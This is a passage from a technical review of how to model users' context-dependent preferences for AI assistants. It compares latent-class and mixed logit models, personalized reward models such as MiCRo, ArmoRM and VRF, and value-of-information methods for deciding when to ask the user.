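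The result is stronger evidence for context-dependent preferences than for discrete profiles. The model was a hierarchical Bayesian regression without latent classes, so the study did not test whether a drinker has two profiles, five or a continuous range. The respondents also reported their preferences for settings named in a survey, and asking someone which beer they like on the beach and which at dinner may suggest that the answers should differ.

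The finding about motives implies that a router needs information about the user as well as the situation. If the same party makes one guest want to meet strangers and another want to talk to old friends, a shared rule that maps settings to profiles will fail for one of them. Similarly, a meeting in ten minutes may make one user want a three-line answer and another want every detail.

### Profiles shared between people

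A new user has too few recorded choices for a model to estimate even one profile, let alone several. One remedy is to learn a small set of patterns from all users and estimate only how each user relates to them. *An online updating method for time-varying preference learning* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2020) does this for travelers. Each traveler has a membership vector, a list of weights that add up to 1 and show how closely the traveler resembles each shared pattern.

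Zhu's (2020) dissertation on the same method, *Individual Preference Learning with Collaborative Learning Framework*, illustrates it with cycling to work. In the first pattern, the preference for cycling is 1 on sunny days, 1 on cloudy days and 0 on rainy days. In the second, it is 0, −1 and −1. Someone who is 70% the first pattern and 30% the second has preferences of 0.7, 0.4 and −0.3. This person cycles on cloudy days but not on rainy ones, although neither pattern alone changes from positive to negative with the weather.

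A latent-class model also gives each person a list of weights, but each weight is the probability that the person belongs to a particular class. If a traveler has a weight of 0.7 for the keen cyclists' class, that weight approaches 0 or 1 with enough choices. In the collaborative model, a weight of 0.7 describes the traveler and may stay at 0.7 however much data arrives. The collaborative model is a compromise between discrete profiles and continuous variation because it uses a few readable patterns but lets people lie anywhere between them.

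Zhu and colleagues' model predicted behavior more accurately than the other models they tried, both in simulations and on real people's choices. The real data came from an online experiment in which people made a sequence of 13 choices about when to leave for work. The fitted patterns were cubic functions of a choice's position in the sequence and did not depend on the weather or any other context. The experiment therefore tested whether shared patterns help to track gradual change, not whether a preference returns when the same situation recurs.

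Updates also take little computation because the system re-estimates the shared patterns only occasionally, perhaps once a week, and adjusts a traveler's weights whenever new choices arrive. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. All users share a set of reward directions, and each user's weights are the population's weights plus a personal deviation. Each user has only one deviation, so the model describes differences between people. To represent the example user, it would need one deviation for work and another for study.

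Reward models can also learn a stock of alternatives without any information about users. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, trained 100 small output layers, or heads, on top of one language model. All heads learned from the same comparisons, but each had a different fixed random component, so they could settle on different readings of the data. The method, HyRe, then weights the heads with a few labeled comparisons from the target user or task:

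weight(k) ∝ exp(−number of comparisons that head k gets wrong).

Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37 before the weights are rescaled. If the example user's two profiles were the only heads and started with equal weights, one choice of long over terse would leave 27% of the weight on the work head, while a full Bayesian update would leave only 2%. On a test set about questions that a model should refuse to answer, the gentler rule reached 71% accuracy after ten examples, compared with 62% for an update based on the heads' probabilities. Lee and colleagues explain that a single mislabeled example can drive a good head's weight almost to zero under the probability-based update.

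On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, HyRe raised a two-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 88.4% to 89.7% with ten examples per task type. With one example per type, accuracy fell to 86.5%. Reweighting can only use preferences the heads already contain. On data where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, reweighting the heads toward harmlessness raised accuracy on harmlessness from 51% to 58%, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 73%.

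HyRe applies one set of weights to every later input. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a mixture of experts, which chooses weights for each input. If the example user supplied five comparisons at work, HyRe would still favor terse answers in the evening's study session. Separate weights for each context would solve this, but the user would have to label examples in every context.

### MiCRo, a context-aware mixture of reward models

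In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) train a router to choose the weights instead. They began with two datasets of rated answers: HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and RPR, which has nine, including clarity, scientific rigor and humor. For each attribute, they turned the ratings into comparisons with a winner and a loser. They then pooled the comparisons without the attribute labels and left out pairs in which the same answer won on every attribute. The training data therefore contained contradictions, because one answer could beat another on clarity and lose to it on humor.

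The first stage trains K reward heads on top of a frozen three-billion-parameter reward model, with five heads for HelpSteer2 and ten for RPR. A small router reads the prompt x and gives each head a weight w(k | x). The probability of the observed choice is

P(chosen over rejected) = Σ over k of w(k | x) × σ(r(k, chosen) − r(k, rejected)),

where r is a head's score and σ the logistic function. This is the latent-class logit with a new class for every comparison. Training minimizes the average negative logarithm of this probability plus an entropy penalty, 0.5 × Σ w(k | x) log w(k | x). With two heads, the sum in the penalty is 0 when one head has all the weight and −0.69 when they share it equally, so the penalty discourages the router from giving everything to one head.

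The heads did specialize. One of the ten RPR heads identified the clearer answer in 100% of test pairs but the more creative one in only 33%. Another scored 28% on clarity and 90% on creativity. But most of the heads seem to fall into two groups rather than ten distinct profiles. Three did very well on clarity, rigor and factual accuracy and poorly on creativity, storytelling and humor. Six showed roughly the reverse, and one did reasonably well on most attributes. In Shen and colleagues' tests, extra heads did little harm to the first stage, although they made the router harder to train.

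The second stage teaches the router to use context. The researchers took 50 comparisons per attribute, 250 for HelpSteer2 and 450 for RPR, and added a written criterion to each prompt, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. For every comparison, the Hedge algorithm, a standard method for weighting experts by their past performance, computes target weights:

new weight(k) ∝ old weight(k) × p(k)^(1/τ),

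where p(k) is the probability that head k gave to the observed choice and τ is a temperature. With τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule, and it would take the example user's work profile from 0.75 to 0.05 as before. Shen and colleagues set τ to 0.001 or 0.0001. At those values the target puts nearly all the weight on the head that predicted the choice best, even if it won by a small margin. The router then learns to produce these weights from the prompt and the criterion, so it needs no labeled choices from a new user.

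These are the average accuracies, including two tests on RPR after training on other data:

| Training data | Test data | Single reward | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| RPR | RPR | 0.659 | 0.784 | 0.822 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.813 |
| preference-700K | RPR | 0.800 | 0.790 | 0.811 |

Much of the 16-point gain on RPR comes from a weak baseline. The single reward model trained on RPR's contradictory comparisons picked the more rigorous answer only 33% of the time, which is below chance. A single reward model trained on preference-700K, a large collection of ordinary comparisons, scored 80.0% on the same test, and MiCRo's advantage over it was one point. The gain after training on HelpSteer2 was about four points.

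The comparison also favors MiCRo because its router received the criterion and the single reward model did not. A single reward model given "be clear and easy to follow" might have learned to prefer clear answers without separate heads. Without context, using several heads did not reliably help. The mixture with fixed weights beat the single reward model on RPR with the three-billion-parameter base model, but scored 0.606 against 0.622 with the eight-billion-parameter one. MiCRo reached 0.844 with the larger base model. ArmoRM, which was trained on detailed ratings of separate attributes, scored 0.840 on RPR, above the smaller MiCRo model.

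Choosing the right head seems harder than learning the heads. When Shen and colleagues weighted MiCRo's heads using HyRe, which relied on 16 labeled test examples per attribute, accuracy on RPR rose from 0.822 to 0.897. MiCRo's router did worse than the single reward model on some attributes, such as storytelling, where it scored 0.753 against 0.838. With 150 training examples per attribute, the router's storytelling accuracy rose to 0.803.

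Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data can remove when the choices come from several groups. For the example user, a model that is given the context predicts choices between terse and long answers with an average loss of 0.09 (the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice). A model with a single score per answer can at best give the terse answer a 74% probability, for a loss of 0.57. A two-profile mixture without information about whether the user is working or studying makes the same prediction and has the same loss. The proof applies to any prediction made from the prompt and the two answers alone, not just to Bradley–Terry models. The result is an argument for finding out the context, and profiles are only one way to use that information.

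MiCRo's training comparisons include no user identities, and Shen and colleagues describe the groups behind the heads as subpopulations, so the work does not show that one person has several profiles. The contexts are explicit criteria, some of which the researchers derived from the instructions to annotators. The router matches a stated request, such as one for expansive detail, to the head that rewards it, whereas an assistant usually has to infer that wish from a project name, the hour or the last few messages. Shen and colleagues leave such implicit context to future work and note that few public datasets contain rich information about users' contexts.

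### Several interests in one recommender account

Recommender systems face a similar problem, and some keep several interest vectors for each user. In a simple system, every item and every user has a vector, and an item's score is the inner product of the two. Suppose a user likes jazz, at (1, 0), and cooking, at (0, 1). The average of the two interests, (0.5, 0.5), gives pure jazz and pure cooking a score of 0.5 each, but gives an item at (0.7, 0.7), perhaps a documentary about a jazz club's kitchen, a score of 0.7. If the system instead stores both interests and uses the better match, jazz and cooking score 1 and the documentary scores 0.7.

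*An Interpretable Preference Learning Model Admitting Dynamic and Context-Dependent Preferences* extends this kind of model by letting preferences depend on context. The model infers latent motivations behind a user's choices and represents each one as a distribution over items. It predicted choices better than seven other algorithms on three real-world datasets.

Several interests are easier to serve than several profiles because a page of recommendations can show jazz and cooking side by side and let the user choose. The system doesn't need to know which interest is active. An assistant usually gives one answer, which can't be both terse and long. Success with several interest vectors therefore shows that one average describes many users badly, but not that a system can recognize when a user switches from one set of preferences to another.

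### Profiles that users declare

The user can also indicate the context directly, so that a router doesn't have to infer it from the wording of a request. Someone might keep one project for the office and another for a course, with different instructions in each, and opening the course project identifies the context. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both added memory that can be confined to a single project, so that what the assistant learns in one does not influence its answers in another.

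A declared profile can still be the wrong one, because people usually divide projects by subject, while their preferences may depend on time pressure or audience. In a single thesis project, a student may want patient explanations for most of the year and one-line fixes the night before the deadline. Strict separation also requires more data. If the user dislikes bullet points everywhere, the system has to learn this again in each project. A general profile with exceptions for each project would avoid the repetition.

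Declared profiles would also produce records that MiCRo's training data lack, of one identifiable person making choices in several contexts and marking the context each time. Researchers could then check whether two or three profiles account for that person's choices across a dozen projects.

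## The case for continuous variation: mixed logit and context-conditioned rewards

Many contexts differ only by degree. A deadline may be ten minutes, an hour or a week away, and a user may know a subject slightly or well. In an example from *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), a kitchen robot can pass directly over a stove that is off, but should keep some distance while the stove heats up and stay further away when it is on high. A function of temperature needs only a rule for how much distance matters as the heat rises, while a list of profiles needs another entry for each temperature at which the robot should behave differently.

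A user can also be in several contexts at once. Someone who is new to a subject and in a hurry may want a short answer that defines its terms, which neither a work profile nor a study profile would provide. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether the user has a deadline, is on a phone or is new to the subject, produce 1,024 possible combinations. If each circumstance adds its own shift to the preference weights, ten shifts cover all 1,024.

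The example user shows how the predictions differ. Let s run from 0 for ordinary work to 1 for unhurried study, and let the weights for terse, medium and long answers be (4 − 4s, 2.5, 4s). The medium answer then scores highest whenever s is between 0.375 and 0.625. Halfway between work and study, the models predict these choices:

| Model | Terse | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two profiles, equally likely | 41% | 18% | 41% |
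| Continuous weights | 27% | 45% | 27% |

Under both profiles, the user chooses the medium answer 18% of the time, so a router that mixes their choice probabilities will predict 18% whatever weights it uses. Adding a third profile for hurried study would fix this case, but estimation would require more data, and there would be two boundaries to locate instead of one.

### Mixed logit

An ordinary logit gives every choice the same weights. A mixed logit lets the weights β follow a probability distribution f, usually a normal one, whose mean and covariance matrix the modeler estimates. Nobody observes the weights behind a particular choice, so the probability of choosing A is an average over all the weights that could have produced it:

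P(A) = ∫ P(A | β) f(β) dβ,

where P(A | β) is the logit rule. The integral has no exact formula. Modelers approximate it by drawing many sets of weights from f, computing the logit probability for each, and averaging.

Suppose that terse answers score 2 points higher than long ones on average across users, and that this gap has a standard deviation of 4. Three users with gaps of −2, 2 and 6 would pick the terse answer with probabilities of 12%, 88% and almost 100%, which average 67%. A user with the average gap would pick it 88% of the time. Variation in the weights therefore moves the predicted shares toward an even split.

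With the right explanatory variables and the right distribution of weights, a mixed logit can approximate almost any random-utility model as closely as one likes. *Sparse Covariance Estimation in Logit Mixture Models* cites a proof of this that McFadden and Kenneth Train published in 2000. The distribution of weights may consist of a few separate points, in which case the model is a latent-class logit. The theorem is therefore a reason to let weights vary, but not a reason to prefer smooth variation over profiles.

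As with latent classes, modelers usually draw the weights once for each person. Krueger, Bansal and colleagues point out in *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2020) that this treats a person's tastes as unique and stable. If people construct their preferences when they choose, or discover them through experience, the weights should also vary from one choice to the next.

### Two levels of variation

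Bhat and Castelar (2002) and Hess and Rose (2009) estimated models with a second level. The population has an average set of weights μ. Each person n has a baseline b(n) somewhere around it, and the weights on occasion t fall somewhere around the person's baseline:

b(n) ~ Normal(μ, Ω_B),

β(n, t) ~ Normal(b(n), Ω_W).

The probability of one person's record is then

L(n) = ∫ [ Π over t of ∫ P(y(t) | β) h(β | b) dβ ] f(b) db,

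where y(t) is the choice on occasion t, h is the distribution around the baseline, and f is the distribution of baselines. The inner integral averages over the weights the person might have had on one occasion, and the outer integral averages over possible baselines. Setting Ω_W to zero gives back the model in which each person's weights never change.

Ω_B is the between-person covariance matrix and Ω_W is the within-person one. Their diagonal entries are the variances of the weights, and their off-diagonal entries are the covariances between weights, which can differ between the two matrices. For example, users who like long answers may also like technical vocabulary, perhaps because many of them are specialists, but any one user may want plainer words when they want a longer explanation. Length and technicality would then have a positive covariance in Ω_B and a negative one in Ω_W. In a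 model that merged the two levels, these covariances might cancel out.

For the example user, the weights on terse and long answers each have a within-person variance of 3, and their covariance is −3, so whenever one weight rises, the other falls by the same amount. But a normal distribution with these values describes the user poorly. It gives terse answers a mean lead of 2 points over long ones, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and puts the two weights within 2 points of each other on 38% of occasions. The user's actual weights always differ by 4 points. If preferences really do come in two kinds, a normal distribution assigns probability to intermediate preferences that the user never has.

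### Estimating the two levels

Becker, Danaf and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Estimator for Logit Mixtures with Inter- and Intra-Consumer Heterogeneity*, estimate the model with a Gibbs sampler. This algorithm draws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. Over many rounds, the draws come to represent how probable different values are, given the data. Each round has five steps:

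1. Draw the population average μ from a normal distribution centered on the mean of the current baselines.
2. Draw Ω_B, using the scatter of the baselines around μ.
3. Draw Ω_W, using the scatter of each person's occasion weights around their baseline.
4. Draw each person's baseline from a normal distribution centered between μ and the average of that person's occasion weights.
5. Draw the weights for each occasion, using the person's baseline and the choice made on that occasion.

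The compromise in step 4 protects against reading too much into a short record. If the two variances are equal, as Chen and colleagues found for the weight on length, the estimated center for a person with six conversations is six sevenths their own average and one seventh the population's. With one conversation, each counts for half. These fractions assume that the weight in each conversation is known exactly. In real data the weights are estimated, so the population average would count for more.

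Only step 5 uses the choices directly. It has no exact formula either, so the sampler proposes a small change to the weights, then accepts or rejects it. Suppose a user's baseline lead for terse over long is 2 points, with a within-person standard deviation of 2, and the user has just picked a long answer. Moving the lead for this occasion from 2 to 0 makes the choice 4.2 times as probable, but a lead of 0 is only 0.61 times as probable as a lead of 2, given the baseline. The product of these two ratios is 2.5, and the sampler always accepts a move when the product exceeds 1. The reverse move has a product of 0.39, so the sampler would accept it 39% of the time.

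The extra level is slow to estimate. With 2,000 simulated people, Becker and colleagues needed 15.5 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for a model without within-person variation. Krueger and colleagues replaced sampling with variational inference, which adjusts the means and variances of simple distributions to match the true distribution as closely as possible. In their simulations, this was 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than two alternatives, with comparable or better accuracy.

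### What the second level adds

Becker and colleagues first tested the model on simulated people who each made eight choices, picking one of three cars or none. When within-person variation was twice as large as between-person variation, a model that ignored it underestimated the average preference for large cars by 10%, while the two-level model was off by 1%. Ignoring within-person variation also distorted the estimated differences between people, making the spread 13% too wide for electric cars and 10% too narrow for large ones.

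They then analyzed a week of GPS records from 357 people in Basel, who made 10,202 choices among car, public transit, bicycle and walking. Letting each person's value of travel time vary from trip to trip added one parameter and greatly improved the fit, raising the log-likelihood from −9,909 to −9,508. The standard deviation of the logarithm of this value was 0.82 both between people and between one person's trips. A traveler who typically values an hour at 14 francs would therefore value it at 6 to 31 francs on about two thirds of trips.

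This is good evidence against constant weights, but it does not show that the model can predict the next trip. The average probability that the model gave to the actual choice rose from 50% to 60%, but it computed those probabilities with weights that it had partly inferred from the same choices. In the simulations, where new choices were available for testing, the gain was small:

| Within-person variation relative to between-person | Constant weights | Two levels |
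|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Half | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Equal | 61.5% | 61.6% |
| Double | 53.5% | 54.0% |
| Ten times | 33.0% | 36.6% |

The figures are average predicted probabilities of the option the simulated person later chose. They show little gain because the model describes the spread of a person's preferences without indicating which preference applies now. Before a new occasion, it can only average over the distribution around the baseline. For the example user, the normal distribution described above would put the chance of preferring a terse answer to a long one at about 70%, both at nine in the morning in the office and at nine in the evening with a textbook. The two-level model is less likely to be overconfident, which helps when preferences vary a lot, but an assistant that has to choose one answer would still choose the terse one both times.

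Some of the random variation may well come from unrecorded context. Becker and colleagues note that their GPS data contained little information about each trip. If a traveler values time highly only when late for work, recording the trip's purpose and when the traveler was due would turn much of the variation captured by Ω_W into a predictable shift.

The basic two-level model also assumes normal distributions and gives everyone the same Ω_W, so everyone's preferences are equally changeable. *Logit mixture with inter and intra-consumer heterogeneity and flexible mixing distributions* (Danaf, Atasoy and Ben-Akiva, 2019) addresses this by adding latent classes, each with its own average weights and its own pair of covariance matrices. One class might contain people who nearly always want short answers, and another might contain people whose preference depends heavily on the day. When the data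 came from two or more distinct classes, this version fitted and predicted better than a model with one class. The classes group people rather than occasions, so a person can belong to a discrete class and still have preferences that vary continuously.

### Letting context move the weights

To predict which preference applies, a model needs the context as an input. The transport researchers Łukawska, Jensen and Rodrigues provide one in *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model*. A neural network reads the context c of each occasion and computes a shift, which the model adds to the person's own weights:

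β(n, t) = b(n) + d(c(n, t)).

The modeler chooses which weights can change with context, and the network learns how much they change. It combines yes-or-no and continuous variables, so the effect of rain can depend on whether it is dark. Everyone's choices train the same network, so the model can predict how a context will affect someone who has never been in it.

The standard alternative is to multiply attributes by context variables and estimate a coefficient for each resulting term. In simulations with two yes-or-no context variables, this method and the network predicted held-out choices about equally well. With 500 people and ten choices each, the network estimated shifts of 1.19, 2.13 and 3.25, where the true values were 1, 2 and 3.

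The network did better when one context variable was continuous. The variable's true effect rose steeply at first and then leveled off near 2. The standard model included only whether the variable was present, so it estimated a single shift of 1.77. That is nearly right at high values, but at a value of 0.1 it is almost five times the true shift of 0.36. For people neither model was fitted to, the log-likelihood was −916 with the network and −962 with the standard model. However, the comparison put the standard model at a disadvantage, because a modeler could have given it the continuous variable or several ranges of it.

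The researchers then applied the model to 119,448 bicycle trips by 8,555 people in and around Copenhagen, recorded by GPS in cyclists' head-protection devices. The context variables were darkness, recent rainfall and whether the trip was for leisure or a practical purpose such as commuting. Cyclists minded extra distance 25% more on practical trips than on leisure trips in daylight. They preferred areas near water, but less after dark. They disliked gravel on practical trips in the dark almost as much as they disliked cobblestones on leisure trips by day.

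The effects of darkness and practical purpose were roughly additive for distance but not for areas near water. For distance, the shift on a practical trip in the dark (−2.27) was close to the sum of the separate shifts for darkness (−0.29) and practical purpose (−2.06). For areas near water, the combined shift (−0.29) was about half the sum (−0.55). The study reports these shifts without standard errors, so the smaller differences may be noise.

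Context improved the model's accuracy only modestly. The model with context identified the chosen route 40.7% of the time, compared with 38.4% for a mixed logit without context, and the average probability of the chosen route rose from 24.2% to 26.4%. Both models were evaluated on the full set of trips used to estimate them, not on held-out choices as in the simulation. Adding context increased estimation time by only a fifth, from 39 to 47 minutes.

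The shifts may also partly reflect differences between people. The cycling model let only the weights on types of surroundings, such as green or industrial areas, vary between people, so everyone had the same base weight on distance. If people who often ride for leisure mind distance less on all their trips, the model would attribute part of that difference to the purpose of the trip. Comparing the same cyclist's practical and leisure trips would separate the two explanations, as would giving each person their own weight on distance.

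The main assumption is that a given context shifts everyone's weights by the same amount. This may be reasonable for rain and distance, but it fails when people react to the same context in opposite ways, as they may to an imminent meeting. If half of users shift by −2 and half by +2, the network will learn a shift of 0, as if the meeting didn't matter. The paper suggests letting the shift depend on the individual as well. This would require estimating each user's reaction to each context in addition to their baseline, even for users with short histories.

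### Prompt-dependent rewards

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, applies a similar idea to language models. It first learns to predict 19 ratings of an answer, such as its helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small gating network then reads the prompt x and computes a weight for each rating. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward for answer y is

r(x, y) = Σ over k of w(k | x) × r(k, x, y),

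where r(k, x, y) is the score on rating k. A coding question might put most of the weight on correctness, while a request for comfort might favor other qualities. Developers train the gating network on ordinary comparisons between answers, using the Bradley–Terry model.

ArmoRM is a form of continuous conditioning, although its paper calls it a mixture of experts. Its "experts" are scores for single qualities, not complete preference profiles, and the model combines these scores before it computes a choice probability. MiCRo instead computes a probability from each head and then mixes the probabilities. A weight of one half on each of two MiCRo heads means that either kind of preference is equally likely to apply, whereas equal weights in ArmoRM mean that both qualities matter equally for this prompt. For the example user's two sets of scores, the medium answer gets 45% of the choices at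 the halfway point under ArmoRM's rule and 18% under MiCRo's.

Because the weights cannot be negative, the gating network can give a quality zero weight but cannot penalize it. Modeling a user who wants detail in the evening and brevity at work therefore requires separate scores for detail and brevity, so that weight can shift from one to the other. The weights also depend only on the prompt, so identical prompts get the same weights regardless of user or context.

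### One vector for each user

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the reward depend on the user. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and estimates a vector that represents their preferences, along with a variance for each coordinate. The reward model then scores an answer given the prompt and this vector. VPL uses variational inference to track uncertainty about the vector.

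Later systems gave the vector a simpler role. In reward factorization, all users share K scoring functions, and each user u has a list of weights on them:

r(u, x, y) = Σ over k of w(u, k) × φ(k, x, y).

The formula resembles ArmoRM's, but the weights depend on the user instead of the prompt. The scoring functions still take the prompt as input, so the preferred length can vary with the prompt. But one fixed set of weights cannot represent a user who wants different answers to the same prompt in different situations.

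Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine factorization with VPL's treatment of uncertainty. Their method, VRF, turns each of a user's comparisons i into a normal distribution with mean m(i) and variance v(i), and then merges them:

user variance = 1 / Σ (1/v(i)),

user mean = user variance × Σ (m(i)/v(i)).

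VRF also represents each shared scoring function by a normal distribution, and for each user it puts more weight on the functions whose distributions are closest to the user's own.

The merging rule gives more weight to comparisons that the encoder assigns smaller variances, but it handles a user with two profiles badly. Suppose the encoder represents a choice of terse over long as +1 and the reverse as −1, each with a variance of 1. Three terse choices at work and one long choice during study give a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Four terse choices at work would give a mean of 1 and the same variance. Disagreement between comparisons moves the mean without widening the distribution, so as comparisons accumulate, the distribution narrows around a mild preference that the user never has. The encoder can partly compensate by giving some comparisons larger variances. In one pair of users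 with ten comparisons each, Lee and colleagues found more uncertainty for the user whose choices covered five styles than for the one who kept to two.

VRF allows for disagreement at a later stage, when it predicts a choice. It computes the average lead of one answer over the other across the scoring functions, and also how much that lead varies between them. The more it varies, the closer the prediction moves to 50%:

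P(A over B) = σ( average lead / √(1 + π × variance / 8) ).

If the example user's two profiles were the scoring functions, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, terse would lead long by 2 points on average, with a variance of 12. Plain factorization would predict that the user picks terse 88% of the time. VRF would predict 70%, much closer to the user's actual rate of 74% over all requests. But like the two-level mixed logit, VRF would make the same prediction whether the user was working or studying.

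Lee and colleagues compared VRF with earlier methods on simulated users with very diverse preferences, on judgments of summaries, and on PRISM. These are the percentages of choices that each method predicted correctly, averaging the results for users in the training data and for new users:

| Method | Simulated users | Summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everybody | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
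| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

PAL represents users through shared prototypes, and LoRe is an earlier form of factorization. On PRISM, knowing the user improved results by at most 1.7 points, and VPL and LoRe did no better than a reward model that ignored the user. However, VRF was better calibrated: its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single reward model.

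A lack of data probably explains some of these small gains, since PRISM has only about six conversations per user. Within-person variation, such as the shifts in length preference that Chen and colleagues found, may explain more of them, because a fixed user vector cannot capture it unless the prompt reveals it. Lee and colleagues leave personalization that adapts to the query and to changing preferences to future work.

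Developers can add context to such a system in several ways. They can write it into the prompt ("the user is at work"), if the scoring functions have learned to use it. They can estimate a separate vector for each context, but a PRISM user with two contexts would then have about three conversations for each. Or they can add a shift, learned from all users, to each user's vector, as the cycling model does, but the shift will be wrong for users who react unusually to the context.

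### Training on a user's comparisons at the time of use

Some systems update a user's weights when the comparisons arrive, instead of running the comparisons through a trained encoder. This is test-time training, meaning the model keeps learning while people use it. PAL, LoRe and a related method, PReF, all fit a new user's weights this way and keep the shared parts of the model fixed. This took 83 to 114 milliseconds per user in Lee and colleagues' tests, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for VRF's encoder, excluding the time the language model needs to read the comparisons.

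Each update moves the weights to make the latest choice more probable. Let d be the reward for a terse answer minus the reward for a long one. After the user picks long, an update with a step size of 1 replaces d with d − σ(d). Starting from 0, three such choices in a study session bring d to −0.50, −0.88 and −1.17, so the model now predicts that the user will pick long with 76% probability. If the user goes back to work the next morning, the model will keep favoring long answers until the user has picked terse twice.

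Test-time training could handle context better if it started each session from the user's stored average and trained only on comparisons from similar situations. Whoever selects those comparisons decides which situations count as similar, and a narrow selection leaves very little data, which can hurt accuracy. For example, on the most diverse simulated users, PReF predicted 94% of choices correctly for users in its training data but only 81% for new users, below the 90% of a single reward model.

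### When context changes what matters

A change in weights does not necessarily mean a change in what a person values. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues argue that the owner of the kitchen robot wants safety just as much when the stove is cold. The heat changes how far the robot's distance from the stove matters for safety. They therefore split the reward into two parts:

R(s) = Σ over i of θ(i) × φ′(i, s).

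The state s describes the whole scene, including the stove's temperature. The weights θ are the person's stable priorities. Each calibrated feature φ′ adjusts an ordinary measurement, such as distance from the stove, for the rest of the scene. Every distance gets the same value when the stove is off, but being close gets a much lower value than being far away when it is hot.

The example user can be described in the same terms. Perhaps this person wants to understand the answer without wasting time, and the importance of each aim doesn't change with context. At work the function is familiar, so extra paragraphs take time to read and add no understanding, but when the person is studying, the same paragraphs add a great deal. The weight on length reverses, while the weights on time and understanding stay the same. Someone who believes in one stable preference can therefore accept every context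 effect described so far and attribute it to the features.

Choices between answers cannot show whether context changes a user's priorities or the features they apply to, because the score contains only the product of the two. The distinction matters when the task or the user changes. If context changes only the features, a robot that has learned how a hot stove affects them can reuse that knowledge for another task or for an owner with different priorities, whereas a robot that has learned a separate reward for each situation has to start again.

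To learn the features separately, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues ask people in which of two scenes the robot better respects a single feature, such as keeping its distance from the laptop, rather than which scene they prefer. The answer can depend on context, since a full coffee cup near the laptop is worse than an empty one in the same place. People can also answer that the two scenes are equal, which teaches the robot when a feature doesn't matter. A Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into a calibrated feature, and the robot then learns the person's priorities from ordinary preference questions.

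With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many preference questions as its rivals to reach the same accuracy. With five to ten questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. The simulation suited the method because the researchers generated the users' answers from calibrated features and fixed priorities, the structure the method assumes. Each method also received 100 training questions before the preference questions, far more than most people would answer for an assistant.

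The researchers also tested the method in person with 12 people, who were able to teach the robot how context affected their own preferences, and these effects differed from person to person. The sample is small and limited to robot tasks, but the differences are evidence against the cycling model's assumption that a context shifts everyone's weights in the same way. A system could still learn a shared shift as a starting point and correct it for each person with questions of this kind. For example, an assistant might show a user one long answer and ask whether its length fits better before a meeting or during an evening of study.

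## The case for asking the user

An assistant can have an exact record of both of a user's profiles and still not know which one applies to the current request. The example user types the same request at work and when studying. If nothing else reveals the context, the probability that the user is at work stays at 75% even after ten thousand past choices. The user can settle the question in one word. Asking also works on the first day, when the assistant has no record, and after a lasting change, when the record is out of date.

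### What a question is worth

Let p be the probability that the work profile applies. On average, a terse answer is then worth 4p points, a medium one 2.5 and a long one 4(1 − p). The terse answer is the best choice when p is above 0.625, and the long one when p is below 0.375. In between, the medium answer is best. If the assistant asks and the user replies truthfully, the assistant can give the answer worth 4 either way. The question therefore adds

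4 − max(4p, 2.5, 4(1 − p)),

minus whatever it costs the user to read and answer it.

| Probability of work | Best answer without asking | Its average value | What a truthful reply adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 to 0.625 | Medium | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | Terse | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | Terse | 3.8 | 0.2 |

When both contexts are equally likely, asking is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than 1.5 points. The limit falls to 1.0 when the probability p of one context is 0.75, and to 0.2 when p is 0.95. If the burden of a question is 0.5 points, the assistant should ask whenever p is between 0.125 and 0.875.

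Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation, which comes from the decision theory of the 1960s, to agents built on language models. The value of acting on the current beliefs b is

V(b) = max over actions a of [ Σ over θ of b(θ) × U(θ, a) ],

where θ is what the user might want and U(θ, a) is how well action a satisfies it. For each possible question q, the agent predicts the replies y, updates its beliefs for each reply, and computes

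VoI(q) = Σ over y of p(y | q) × V(b after y) − V(b).

It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds the cost, and otherwise it acts.

Under this rule, uncertainty alone does not justify a question. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer British or American spelling. A question about spelling would remove more uncertainty than a question about context at p = 0.95, but if the user barely notices spelling, the answer is worth almost nothing. The limit also rises with the stakes. If every score in the example were ten times as large, the limit at p = 0.95 would rise from 0.2 to 2. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess in a game about animals earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, at the same cost per question. On the diagnoses, their agent kept asking for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

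The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a test that combined the animal game and the diagnoses, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, however, it scored −0.96, below the 0 points for never asking. An agent with accurate beliefs would not lose points on average by asking, so this one must have overestimated how much its questions would help.

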